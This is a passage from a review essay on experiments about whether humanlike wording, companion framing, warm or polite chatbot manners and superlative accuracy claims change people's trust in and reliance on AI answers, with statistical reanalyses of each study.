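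On the question about personal trust, people chose the humanlike version 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51%. If wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 14% of the time. People also chose the humanlike version 51% of the time on the question about output.

A result that is not statistically significant can still be compatible with a large effect if the sample is small. In this case the sample was large, and the 95% confidence interval for personal trust is narrow:

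0.510 ± 1.96 × √(0.510 × 0.490 ÷ 4,985) = 0.510 ± 0.014

The interval runs from about 49.6% to 52.4%. At the upper end, if two drones were equally appealing, each would win 52.4% of choices when it had the humanlike description and 47.6% when its rival had it. That is a shift of about 5 percentage points, so the experiment excludes an average effect much larger than that. The formula treats all choices as independent, although each person made about eight. If one person's choices were correlated at 0.1, the interval would widen to between 49.2% and 52.8%.

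Some differences between products don't show in the average. People chose the humanlike version about 56% of the time for both recommender systems and personal assistants, and chance would rarely produce either result (p = .004 for each). For example, about 70% of people chose a product called re-Commender when it had the humanlike description, and 58% when it had the plain one.

The researchers ran the experiment twice and changed which products had which kind of wording, so the effect of the words can be separated from the effect of the products. In the first study, recommender systems and personal assistants were described with words for thinking, and participants chose the humanlike versions 56.5% of the time. In the second, the same products were described with words for independent action, and participants chose the humanlike versions 55.0% of the time. Tutoring and shopping products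 now had the words for thinking, and participants chose their humanlike versions only 49.8% of the time. The advantage stayed with the same products when the wording changed, which counts against the idea that "knows" and "decides" are especially powerful words.

Inie and colleagues also report that people preferred a plain description of Judy, a legal system with a human name. Their published counts suggest that the plain version was chosen more often because more people saw it (about 346, compared with 274 for the humanlike version). People chose the plain version 50% of the time when it appeared and the humanlike version 47% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

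A forced choice has limits as a measure of trust. Many participants commented that they distrusted both products and had picked the less bad one, often the one that could do less harm if it failed. One wrote, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people". A forced choice also can't detect an effect shared by both products. If reading that one drone "decides" made people trust all drones more, trust in both products would rise and the choice between them would stay the same. Also, no one could overrely on these products because none of them existed.

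### Reading about AI

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, avoided the forced choice by measuring people's opinions before and after they read about AI. Participants read seven or eight pages taken from published articles, either about large language models or about recommendation systems such as those on Netflix and Amazon. The researchers edited each set into two versions with the same content, one that described AI in human terms and one that used plain language. For example, the humanlike version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

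The 815 participants, all in the United States, had passed a reading test on the articles. They answered questions on whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it would replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, who is responsible when AI causes harm, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers calculated 13 outcomes from the answers.

Hou and colleagues analysed these with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means that the data are five times as likely if the wording has no effect as they are if it has an effect of the kind the researchers assumed. This method can distinguish evidence of no effect from data too weak to favour either hypothesis. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on whether AI would equal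 human teachers. For language models alone, there was weak evidence of an effect on that outcome, evidence against an effect on seven others and inconclusive evidence on the remaining five.

The results also bear on the argument about accountability. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. If humanlike wording hides the people behind a system, readers of the humanlike version should have blamed the developer less and the AI more. The evidence favoured the wording having no effect on how participants ranked any of the three.

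To check whether reading could change people's opinions of AI within a single survey, the researchers gave 97 of the participants articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. These readers came to have a much lower opinion of AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. The survey could therefore detect a change of opinion, so the lack of one in the main experiment is informative.

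That reassurance does not extend to every outcome. The articles about danger also lowered confidence in safety testing, but the survey asked different questions on that topic before and after the reading, so some of the change could come from the questions. On several other outcomes, including the responsibility of users and developers, the evidence suggested that even these articles had little or no effect. It is harder to interpret the lack of an effect from humanlike wording on a question that a warning about catastrophe also failed to move. (The changed questions do not affect the main comparison, because readers of both versions answered the same ones.)

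Hou and colleagues measured opinions about AI in general. The outcomes closest to trust were whether people would prefer an AI doctor or teacher to a human one, and wording seemed to affect neither. Participants were not given any AI answers to accept or reject.

An earlier Italian experiment found no clear effect of an introductory text on trust, but it was a weaker test of humanlike wording. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) gave 280 people one of three texts and then asked them to imagine using AI for health, insurance and personal relationships. The text the researchers called "human-centred" was a history of AI, the "technical" text described AI's performance on language and reasoning tasks, and the third was a recipe for tiramisu.

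Average trust did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = .203). Willingness to follow the AI's recommendations averaged 4.25 out of 7 among people who had read the history and 4.30 among those who had read the recipe. Given the standard errors, the history could have raised willingness by at most about 0.2 points. The AI's purpose mattered far more, with insurance rated highest and relationships lowest. But a history of AI can be written in plain language rather than in human terms, so the experiment mainly shows that a short introduction to AI has little effect on trust.

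Describing a chatbot's motives has had a clearer effect. In a 2023 experiment described by Freethink, a technology news site, 310 people talked for about half an hour with a mental health chatbot. The researchers had told one group that it had no motives, another that it cared about their wellbeing and a third that it would try to deceive them. According to Guidi and colleagues' summary, these statements significantly changed how trustworthy, empathetic and effective people thought the chatbot was. Unlike the verb "knows", a statement about motives indicates how a system will treat its user. People who expect a chatbot to deceive them have good reason to distrust it, whether or not they think of it as human.

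### Machines, tools or companions

The most informative experiments measured belief, stated trust and reliance separately. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos of less than five minutes each for *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining complex behaviour by its physical causes, by what it is designed to do, and by beliefs and intentions. The first video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. The second presented them as tools and explained what tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All three had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion.

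In November 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of computing to watch one of the videos or none. Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. In August 2025 they repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, using only ten of the capacities and adding a test of reliance.

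| Measure | Companion video | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities, such as remembering (1 to 7) | 5.00 | 4.47 (all other groups) |
| Emotional capacities (1 to 7) | 2.15 | 1.62 (all other groups) |
| Bodily capacities (1 to 7) | 1.14 | 1.12 (all other groups) |
| How humanlike language models are (1 to 7) | 2.62 | 2.15 (all other groups) |
| Trust in their output (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.77 (tool video) |
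| Agreement with an AI's answers | 76.6% | 75.8% (no video) |

The companion video made people attribute more thought and feeling to language models. The effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video had referred to, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard. It appeared again in the second experiment. However, ratings for emotional capacities stayed low even after the companion video, averaging barely above 2 on a scale that starts at 1.

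However, people who watched the companion video said they trusted the output of language models almost half a point less than people who watched the tool video did. The other two groups were in between. Critics of humanlike language would predict the opposite, though the tool video may have raised trust by explaining what language models are useful for.

To measure reliance, the researchers asked each participant in the second experiment eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether all people are born with fingerprints. Each question came with an answer and a short explanation from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 75.8% of the time without a video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video. The differences were not statistically significant.

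The difference between the companion video and no video was 0.8 points. With about 1,200 answers in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 3.4 points, or somewhat more because some answers came from the same person. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect on reliance, but not one of two or three points.

The researchers' other results also suggest a small effect. People who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often, and each extra point on the scale was associated with about 1.18 times the odds of agreement. If that link were causal, the half-point rise in attributed capacities from the companion video would increase agreement by only about one and a half percentage points, which is too little for this experiment to detect.

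Believing that AI has feelings may make people follow it less. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 people. Those who saw more intelligence in a language model took more of its advice, while those who attributed more experience to it, such as emotions, took less. The companion video raised both kinds of belief, so their effects could partly cancel out. These findings are correlations, and Chen and colleagues found no clear link between emotional capacities and agreement. Still, the correlations offer a plausible reason why seeing AI as more human need not mean following it more.

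Using the system also weakened the video's effect on beliefs. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated language models' cognitive capacities after working with Theta gave an average rating of 5.41, compared with 5.83 among those who rated them beforehand. Theta was unusually unreliable, so a more reliable system might not have had the same effect.

### Answers that contradict themselves

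The machine video did change how people responded to one kind of answer. Half of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta said that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, that the government had completely banned diving there, and that tour companies offered dives. Across all groups, participants agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the contradictory ones.

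The group that watched the machine video accepted consistent answers 87% of the time and contradictory answers 57% of the time. The averages imply rates of about 84% and 64% for the other three groups combined. The machine video made people about 7 percentage points less likely to accept a contradictory answer and perhaps slightly more likely to accept a consistent one, which is why their overall agreement hardly differed from the other groups'. The interaction was statistically significant (p = .012), but nobody has yet replicated it.

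Chen and colleagues suggest that presenting AI as a machine may help people remain vigilant. Vigilance is useful only if the warning sign indicates an error, but in this experiment Theta's contradictory answers were right exactly as often as its consistent ones. Participants' greater caution about contradictions therefore did not make them more accurate. They were correct on 45.1% of questions with consistent answers and 44.9% of those with contradictory ones.

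The reason follows from the measures of acceptance defined earlier. When an AI is right on half of a set of two-option questions, a user's accuracy is:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (H − F)

H and F are the shares of right and wrong answers accepted. If a user lowers both by the same amount, accuracy does not change. It rises only if the user gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In this experiment participants accepted about 71% of Theta's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.29. This is slightly worse than chance, although the gap between the two rates was not quite statistically significant. The researchers had chosen questions that people were unlikely to know the answers to, and some of the wrong answers match common misconceptions, such as that the platypus is the only mammal that lays eggs.

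The accuracy figures compare kinds of answer, not videos, so they don't show whether one video improved people's judgment. A fall in acceptance of contradictory answers also does not by itself mean that overreliance fell.

Contradictions are probably a better warning sign outside the laboratory than in it. If an AI's contradictory answers were right only 30% of the time, accepting 57% of them instead of 64% would raise a user's accuracy on those questions by about 3 points. Ordinary errors, which come with a consistent explanation, are harder to catch because they lack this warning, and the machine video gave people no visible protection against them. People who work with a capable AI system will see few errors that contradict themselves within a paragraph.

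### Years of repetition

All these experiments measured the effect of one text or video within minutes, but people hear for years that AI "thinks" and "learns". If one article raised trust by a hundredth of a point on a 7-point scale, no experiment described here could detect it, yet a hundred such articles would raise trust by a full point if their effects accumulated. If each effect faded before the next article appeared, they would add almost nothing. Hou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both call for longer studies for this reason.

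Years of repetition also affect the comparison groups. Everyone who read a plain description had already encountered humanlike ones, along with the phrase "artificial intelligence". Eight pages of careful prose may be too little to undo the effects of that exposure. The experiments therefore estimate the effect of reading one more humanlike text. They can't show what people would think of AI if nobody had ever described it in human terms.

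Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring change over time, with two samples taken nine months apart. The average rating for cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, while the rating for emotional capacities stayed about the same. Belief in machine minds therefore does not appear to be growing steadily. But the researchers selected the first sample by how much people said they knew about AI and the second by how seldom they used chatbots, so the fall may reflect who took part.

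A better test would vary how AI is described to people over months. For example, a news organisation could describe AI in plain terms to a random half of its subscribers and in human terms to the other half, with the same facts in both versions. After a year, researchers could compare how many of an AI system's errors each group accepted.

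## Humanlike voice, pronouns and manner

A chatbot can seem human without anyone describing it that way. It may speak aloud, call itself "I", make jokes or sympathise with its user. These cues could affect people more than a description does, because they recur in every reply and appear alongside the answer. People who watched the video that presented language models as companions saw it once, before they had any answers to judge. Someone who asks a friendly chatbot about a drug dose experiences its friendliness while deciding whether to trust the answer. A warm tone may also be harder to discount than an advertisement, because it contains no claim that people could dismiss as sales talk.

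The effect of design is also harder to isolate than the effect of description. Researchers can describe one system in two ways without changing its answers, but changing its manner changes the answers too. For example, warm replies tend to be longer, so if people accept them more often, the extra length may be the reason.

### From cue to acceptance

Suppose a bank gives its chatbot a human name, a photograph and a chatty style, and a customer comes to feel that it has a mind. She may then trust its competence, assuming that it understands her finances as an adviser would, or its goodwill, assuming that it wants her to do well. Psychologists call these cognitive and affective trust. Either could lead her to skip looking up the fees on the fund it recommends and so accept a wrong figure. Misplaced trust in its competence is dangerous when the chatbot makes mistakes, but misplaced trust in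 its goodwill is dangerous even if every figure is right, when the bank earns more from one fund than from another.

Few studies measure whether people become suspicious of an AI's answer or check it before relying on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to plausible but false answers from AI. It distinguishes reliance from scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it against another source). It classifies all 18 studies as examining reliance, six as examining verification and only two as examining scepticism. When a cue changes reliance, researchers therefore often assume that the cue made people more or less suspicious. But suspicious people may not check an answer, or may check it and still miss the error.

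### Stated trust

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of a voice and the word "I" on 2,165 American adults. Participants asked a simulated chatbot 20 set questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone read the same answers except for the opening, which was either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Some people also heard a computer-generated voice read the answers aloud. After each answer, participants rated how accurate it was, how risky an error would be and whether they would check it elsewhere.

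The voice made the chatbot seem more human and its answers more accurate. It had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people found the system overall, on perceived risk or on their stated intention to check the answers. The word "I" did not make the chatbot seem more human. It made answers about medications seem more accurate and less risky, but answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues suggest that "I" may make the chatbot sound like an expert on medications but like someone offering only an opinion on careers. The word appeared only in a stock opening phrase, which participants may have stopped reading.

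All of these outcomes were ratings. The researchers did not compare ratings of right and wrong answers, so we can't tell from the higher accuracy ratings whether the voice led to overtrust. The risk ratings measured how bad an error would be, not how likely one was.

In a more recent experiment, humanlike cues also did not significantly change stated trust. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) had 1,256 people ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The researchers varied the chatbot's picture (a person or a computer), name ("David" or a code) and style (friendly or machine-like). After it recommended an investment, participants rated it on 7-point scales. The friendly style made it seem more human by 0.29 points, the picture of a person by 0.20 and the name "David" by 0.01. None of the cues, alone or in combination, significantly affected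 trust in its competence or goodwill.

Yet participants who saw the adviser as more human did trust it more, with correlations of 0.39 for competence and 0.59 for goodwill. Reani and colleagues argue that design affects trust indirectly, through how human the system seems to each person. The experiment could have missed such an effect. Each extra point of perceived humanlikeness went with about 0.22 points more trust in competence, so the friendly style would be expected to add:

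0.29 × 0.22 = 0.06 points

The margin of error for that comparison is about 0.1 points. However, the correlation might have nothing to do with design, since people who like chatbots may rate them highly on every scale. Either way, the friendly style had little effect on trust in competence.

In a study by Reani and colleagues, in which nobody invested any money, people who saw the adviser as more human rated its recommendation as slightly riskier overall, with a correlation of 0.10. The researchers also conclude, however, that humanlikeness makes advice seem less risky by increasing trust. In their statistical model, humanlikeness is linked to lower perceived risk through trust in competence, but a stronger direct link to higher perceived risk outweighs this.

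Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, measured trust through behaviour as well as ratings. They recruited 400 people in each of Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Participants chatted in their own language with a chatbot based on GPT-4o for four or five minutes about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers varied two sets of chatbot features. The first included a human name, informal language and changes in the speed and length of replies. The second included empathy, warmth and friendly follow-up questions. All participants knew they were talking to AI.

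A chatbot with both sets of features scored 0.39 points higher for humanlikeness than a chatbot with neither, on a scale from 1 to 5. It did not seem more competent or intelligent. Participants then played a trust game, in which they could give the chatbot up to 100 points but would gain from giving only if it gave enough back. The amounts they gave to the most and least humanlike versions differed by 0.002 standard deviations. With about 600 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.11 standard deviations, so the experiment rules out all but a small average effect.

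This is good evidence about trust in a partner's goodwill, at least after a chat about food. It is weaker evidence about reliance on factual answers, because players in a trust game are guessing how generous a partner will be, not whether a statement is true.

Earlier research gives the critics more support. Reani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that combined the results of many studies and found that humanlike features increased trust in robots. Cohn and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trusted an autonomous vehicle more when it had a name, Iris, and a recorded human voice.

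One reason for the difference may be that chatbots now seem human even without added humanlike features. In a preliminary study of 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told their chatbot not to pretend to be human, and 68% of participants still called it somewhat or completely humanlike. When asked what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of conversation, 24% whether it understood their point of view, and fewer than 0.5% consciousness. Every version in the main experiment conversed fluently, so the researchers were comparing a humanlike chatbot with a more humanlike one. A name or a photograph may have mattered more when chatbots were less fluent.

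### Continued use

The most humanlike chatbot led people to write more, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It also wrote more, although the researchers had not told it to, and the chatbot and participants may have encouraged each other to write more. In the preliminary study, 76% of participants said they would like AI to be more humanlike than the version they had just used.

A survey of 173 Americans suggests that some people would accept less accuracy from a chatbot that seems humanlike. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) compared people who used both ChatGPT and Google every day with people who used only Google daily. The daily ChatGPT users rated it as more humanlike (3.97 against 3.03 out of 5) and more trustworthy (4.30 against 3.47). They were also more inclined to agree that they would prefer ChatGPT because it is humanlike, "despite incorrect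 or misleading information" (3.52 against 2.72). But daily use may itself make a chatbot seem more humanlike and more trustworthy, and people who agree with a survey statement might not accept an error they knew about.

If a humanlike manner does lead people to use an AI more, they will get more right answers and more wrong ones. A magical description would have the same effect if it drew more people to an AI.

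### Checking and accepting wrong answers

In their experiment asking 199 people six factual questions, Yazan and colleagues also tested the effect of warmth on errors. They randomly assigned each participant to a neutral or a warm version of the chatbot. Both gave the same facts, but the warm one opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and closed by offering to explore the topic further. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

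A warm manner had no detectable effect on checking, which seemed to be mostly a matter of personal habit. Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. As critics would expect, people who generally trusted chatbots were much less likely to open a website.

The warm version seemed to make participants agree more. It roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (p = .030) and nearly doubled the odds of agreeing with a right one (p = .057). The table shows the acceptance rates implied by the published models for a typical participant, and the discrimination and acceptance threshold calculated from those rates.

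| | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 75% | 85% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 35% | 53% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | −0.14 | −0.56 |

Participants with the warm chatbot accepted answers more readily, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changed, much as in the worked example of a superlative description. Warmth raised the odds of accepting right and wrong answers by almost the same factor, so the data give no reason to think it has a stronger effect on wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers because only that one was statistically significant.

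The estimate is also very imprecise, since the increase in acceptance of wrong answers could be anywhere from 2 to 33 percentage points. With so many tests in the study, a p-value of .030 is modest evidence. Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

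Yazan and colleagues describe the influence as subconscious, partly because only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they had judged the answers. Four of the seven saw the warmth as a fault. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". However, people leave many things out of short explanations, so the other participants may have noticed the tone without mentioning it.

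Another experiment found that a polite manner made people more careful. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2024), in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave people a difficult quiz and help from a polite or neutral chatbot that sometimes gave false answers. According to a review, *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, people with the polite chatbot were better at detecting the false answers and more reluctant to accept answers in general.

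The two results may be compatible. The review groups politeness with cautious or hedged language, and a chatbot that sounds tentative may remind users to think, while one that responds to every question with delight does not. Both manners count as "humanlike", so an experiment on one is weak evidence about the other.

### The effect of any advice

People often follow advice regardless of who or what gives it, so a study that reports only how often they followed a humanlike system can overstate the effect of its humanlike features. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) separated that general tendency from the effect of humanlike features in a simulation of drone warfare.

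Participants saw eight images flash by, each for about two-thirds of a second and each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot had said that it could be wrong, but participants did not know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

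In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a humanlike robot that was either in the room or on a screen. They reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed with them and about 1% of the time when it agreed. Having the robot in the room made no detectable difference.

Participants' first answers were right 72% of the time, but when the robot disagreed, only 54% of their final answers were right. These figures imply that in these cases people gave up about 53% of their right answers and corrected about 72% of their wrong ones. They could still partly tell good advice from bad, but they lost more right answers by following bad advice than they gained by following good advice.

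The second experiment, with 423 people online, compared three robots:

| Robot | Identifications reversed after disagreement |
|---|---|
| Humanlike body, with speech and gestures | 67.9% |
| Plain machine with the same speech | 68.9% |
| Plain machine giving its verdicts in a text box | 65.1% |

People reversed about 65% of their identifications when a plain machine disagreed in writing. The full set of humanlike features added 2.8 percentage points, and the humanlike body added nothing to the effect of speech. With 828 to 876 disagreements per group, the margin of error on the 2.8-point increase is at least 4.5 points. Holbrook and colleagues report a statistically significant effect of the humanlike robot (p = .011), but their test also included cases in which the robot agreed. Even if the increase is real, it is much smaller than the effect of disagreement from any of the robots.

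The experiments also can't show that the high rate of reversal is specific to AI, because nobody received advice from a human. Participants were unsure of what they had seen, and no one told them whether they or the robot had been right. They rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, by 3.78 to 2.85 out of 5. Deferring to a better judge would have been sensible, but they were wrong to assume that an untested robot was one.

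### Countries, knowledge and tasks

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found signs that the same design has different effects in different countries. In Brazil, humanlike features increased people's stated trust in AI, their wish to use it again and their inclination to see it as a friend. In Japan, a chatbot with a human name and informal style but little warmth reduced all three.

These national differences may be partly due to chance. The researchers estimated the effects of three humanlike versions on six outcomes in six countries, a total of 108 comparisons. About five would be statistically significant by chance even if design had no effect anywhere. The same people supplied all six outcomes, so chance results would also tend to cluster within a country and look like a national pattern. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and the researchers call these analyses exploratory.

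Knowledge of the subject may weaken the link between perceived humanlikeness and trust. In Reani and colleagues' model, each extra point of perceived humanlikeness predicts 0.25 points more trust in the adviser's competence among participants who rated their financial knowledge as low, and 0.17 points more among those who rated it as high. But in the experiment on factual questions, people who felt more familiar with a topic were less likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong. People who said they knew more about chatbots and AI were more likely to answer correctly in those cases, although they didn't check more often. People rated their own knowledge and familiarity, so these measures may reflect confidence as much as knowledge.

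The task could matter more than either. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people trust a machine whose features seem to suit the job. A plain device with a camera looks well suited to classifying images, so a face adds little. A face and a sympathetic voice might add more if the job were to judge someone's intentions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser had any moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." These written comments suggest that the readiness to defer in the drone simulation may not extend to openly moral questions, though people who deny relying on a robot may still follow it.

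### When a humanlike system fails

Humanlike design could also reduce trust. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* summarises a theoretical model from the *Academy of Management Review*. The model's premise is that people need to trust someone only if that person could choose to let them down. When a machine seems to have little capacity to think and choose, users rely on its designer and see a failure as a breakdown. If it seems to have more of that capacity, they hold the machine responsible and feel betrayed when it fails. People dislike betrayal and anticipate it, so they may be warier of a humanlike system from the start.

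A name and a voice might then make a system seem more capable and kind, but also make its possible failure more painful. These opposing effects could explain why the average effects on trust are small, though a simpler explanation is that the cues hardly matter. The model also implies that a humanlike system should lose more trust than a plain one after the same mistake, but it is presented without measurements of that loss.

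Some experiments suggest the opposite. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people forgave a chatbot's errors more readily when it was more humanlike. Holbrook and colleagues describe a robot that reacted to its own mistake with humanlike emotion, and people found it more trustworthy than a neutral robot that had made no mistake. Forgiveness would carry a greater risk of overtrust than a sense of betrayal, because a user who forgives a wrong answer may not check the next one, while one who feels betrayed probably will.

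Most of the newer experiments could not have detected either reaction. Holbrook's participants never learned whether the robot was right, and participants who asked a chatbot factual questions found its errors only if they looked for them. A direct test would reveal the same error to users of a plain system and users of a humanlike one, then compare how much each group's trust and acceptance of later answers fell.

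### Design compared with description

Humanlike design reliably makes a system seem more human, and it can lead people to write more to it. The evidence that it makes them accept more wrong answers is weaker. Warmth had the largest estimated effect, at 18 percentage points, but the estimate had a wide range of uncertainty, and politeness had the opposite effect. The talking robots in the drone simulation raised the reversal rate by three or four points at most, while the companion video changed agreement with an AI's answers by less than one point. Design may therefore affect reliance more than description does, but nobody has shown that it does so more reliably. The experiments used different tasks, so their effect sizes are only roughly comparable.

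The evidence is more consistent about which cues make a system seem human or its answers seem accurate. Having a voice read out every answer consistently raised accuracy ratings, while the word "I" in an opening phrase had mixed effects. In the financial experiment, a friendly style did more than a photograph to make the adviser seem human, and a name had almost no effect. These results fit the idea that a cue is stronger when it runs through the whole answer. They also mean that rules banning names and portraits for humanlike chatbots would achieve little if they didn't also cover the chatbot's manner.

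## Claims of superior ability and experiments with sham AI

Superlative framing, such as a claim that a system outperforms experts, differs from other framing, such as a human name or a friendly tone, because it contains information about how often the system is right. If the claim is true, a person who believes it does not overtrust the system.

Suppose that a customer gets 70% of yes-or-no tax questions right on her own, and an advertisement says that a program gets 90% right. Whenever she and the program disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that the program is right is:

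q(1 − p) ÷ [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

Here p is the customer's accuracy and q is the program's. If the advertisement is accurate, the program is right in 79% of their disagreements, so she does better to accept its answers. If the program actually gets only 60% of questions right, it is right in 39% of their disagreements, so she does better to keep her own. A customer who believes the advertisement accepts the program's answers in both cases, but she overtrusts the program only if the advertisement is false.

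A true claim can still mislead. "Right 90% of the time" is an average, and the program may do much worse on unusual tax deductions than on ordinary ones. "Better than accountants" may refer to a test on simple tax returns. Words such as "advanced" or "cutting-edge" include no figure, so nobody can calculate how much trust they warrant.

### Promises and experience

Chen and colleagues note that in several earlier experiments, telling people about a system's accuracy made them rely on it more. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested the effects of both the accuracy people were told and the accuracy they then observed. Both affected how often people changed their predictions to match the model's, and the effect of the stated figure depended on what they observed. Many real users don't get to observe a system's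 accuracy in this way. Someone who follows a program's tax advice may not find out for a year whether it was right, so the advertised figure may be the only one she has.

Claims of superior ability can backfire when people see the system make mistakes. Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree, and Reliability on Operator Interaction With Decision Support Systems*, described human and automated advisers as experts or novices in a luggage-screening task. When the advisers were right only 70% of the time, mistakes by the automated "expert" made people rely on it less than on the human "expert".

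In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) used metaphors to suggest that an AI assistant had low competence, like a toddler's, or high competence. Hidden people played the assistant and gave the same standard of help throughout. Participants who had used it rated it more favourably after a metaphor of low competence, but people deciding whether to try an assistant were drawn to metaphors of high competence. Claims of high competence may therefore attract users and then disappoint them.

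These experiments predate today's chatbots. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) used a real language model and found that people gave higher ratings when they were promised better performance. The study asked 365 people in Britain to choose between two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Both were GPT-4o mini. When people saw only the stars, 95% chose the five-star version. When they also saw that the three-star version used less energy, 39% chose that version.

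In the group that saw the energy labels, users of the three-star version were less satisfied (a median of 5.33, against 6.00 for the five-star version) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. However, people chose their own version, and those who gave up two stars to save energy may already have been more critical of AI. The evidence that the labels affected people's choices is much stronger, because the researchers randomly assigned who saw them.

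The results may conflict because people notice that a product falls short of its claims only when they can judge its quality for themselves. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) describes a video game experiment that fits this explanation. Favourable advance ratings could raise players' opinions of a game that lived up to them, but made a game that fell short seem worse by contrast. The quality of a chatbot's answer is often harder to judge than how fun a game is, so people may believe exaggerated claims about a chatbot for longer.

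### "Basic" and "advanced" AI

The clearest recent evidence that a superlative description can change behaviour comes from a job interview experiment in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 42 students from computer science courses did a practice interview by video. Over the next few days, trained researchers scored each student's answers from 0 to 100 for conciseness and for signs of anxiety, such as filler words and long pauses. The students then rated six of their own answers online, using the same scales, and read about an AI that had supposedly analysed the interview.

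Half of them read that a graduate student had built a "basic" model from a decision tree and 150 interview transcripts. The other half read about an "advanced" model from Meta, a neural network trained on 63 million news articles and over 100 interview transcripts. Everyone had to pass a quiz on the description before continuing. They then saw the researchers' scores, which they believed came from the AI, and rated their answers again.

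Students who had read the advanced description shifted their ratings further towards the AI's (p = .004). If we picked one student at random from each group, the one with the advanced description would have shifted further about 76% of the time, compared with 50% if the description made no difference. These students also agreed more with the AI's written advice and said they were more willing to apply it in future interviews.

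Stated trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Chu and colleagues suggest that a description may affect reliance without affecting trust, the reverse of what critics usually fear. But the experiment was too small to support that conclusion. In the same kind of comparison, the student with the advanced description would have reported more trust about 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 18 points, so trust may have risen as much as reliance did.

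The experiment also can't show that anyone overrelied on the AI. The researchers planted no wrong scores. Trained people had produced the scores, and Chu and colleagues were confident that the scores were reasonably good, so students who moved towards them may have become more accurate. It was also reasonable to expect more from the advanced model, since large neural networks often outperform decision trees on text, although a sceptical student might have noticed that the basic model had learned from more interviews.

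There was no group with a neutral description either, so "advanced" might have made students more willing to accept the AI's scores, or "basic" and the mention of a graduate student might have made them less willing.

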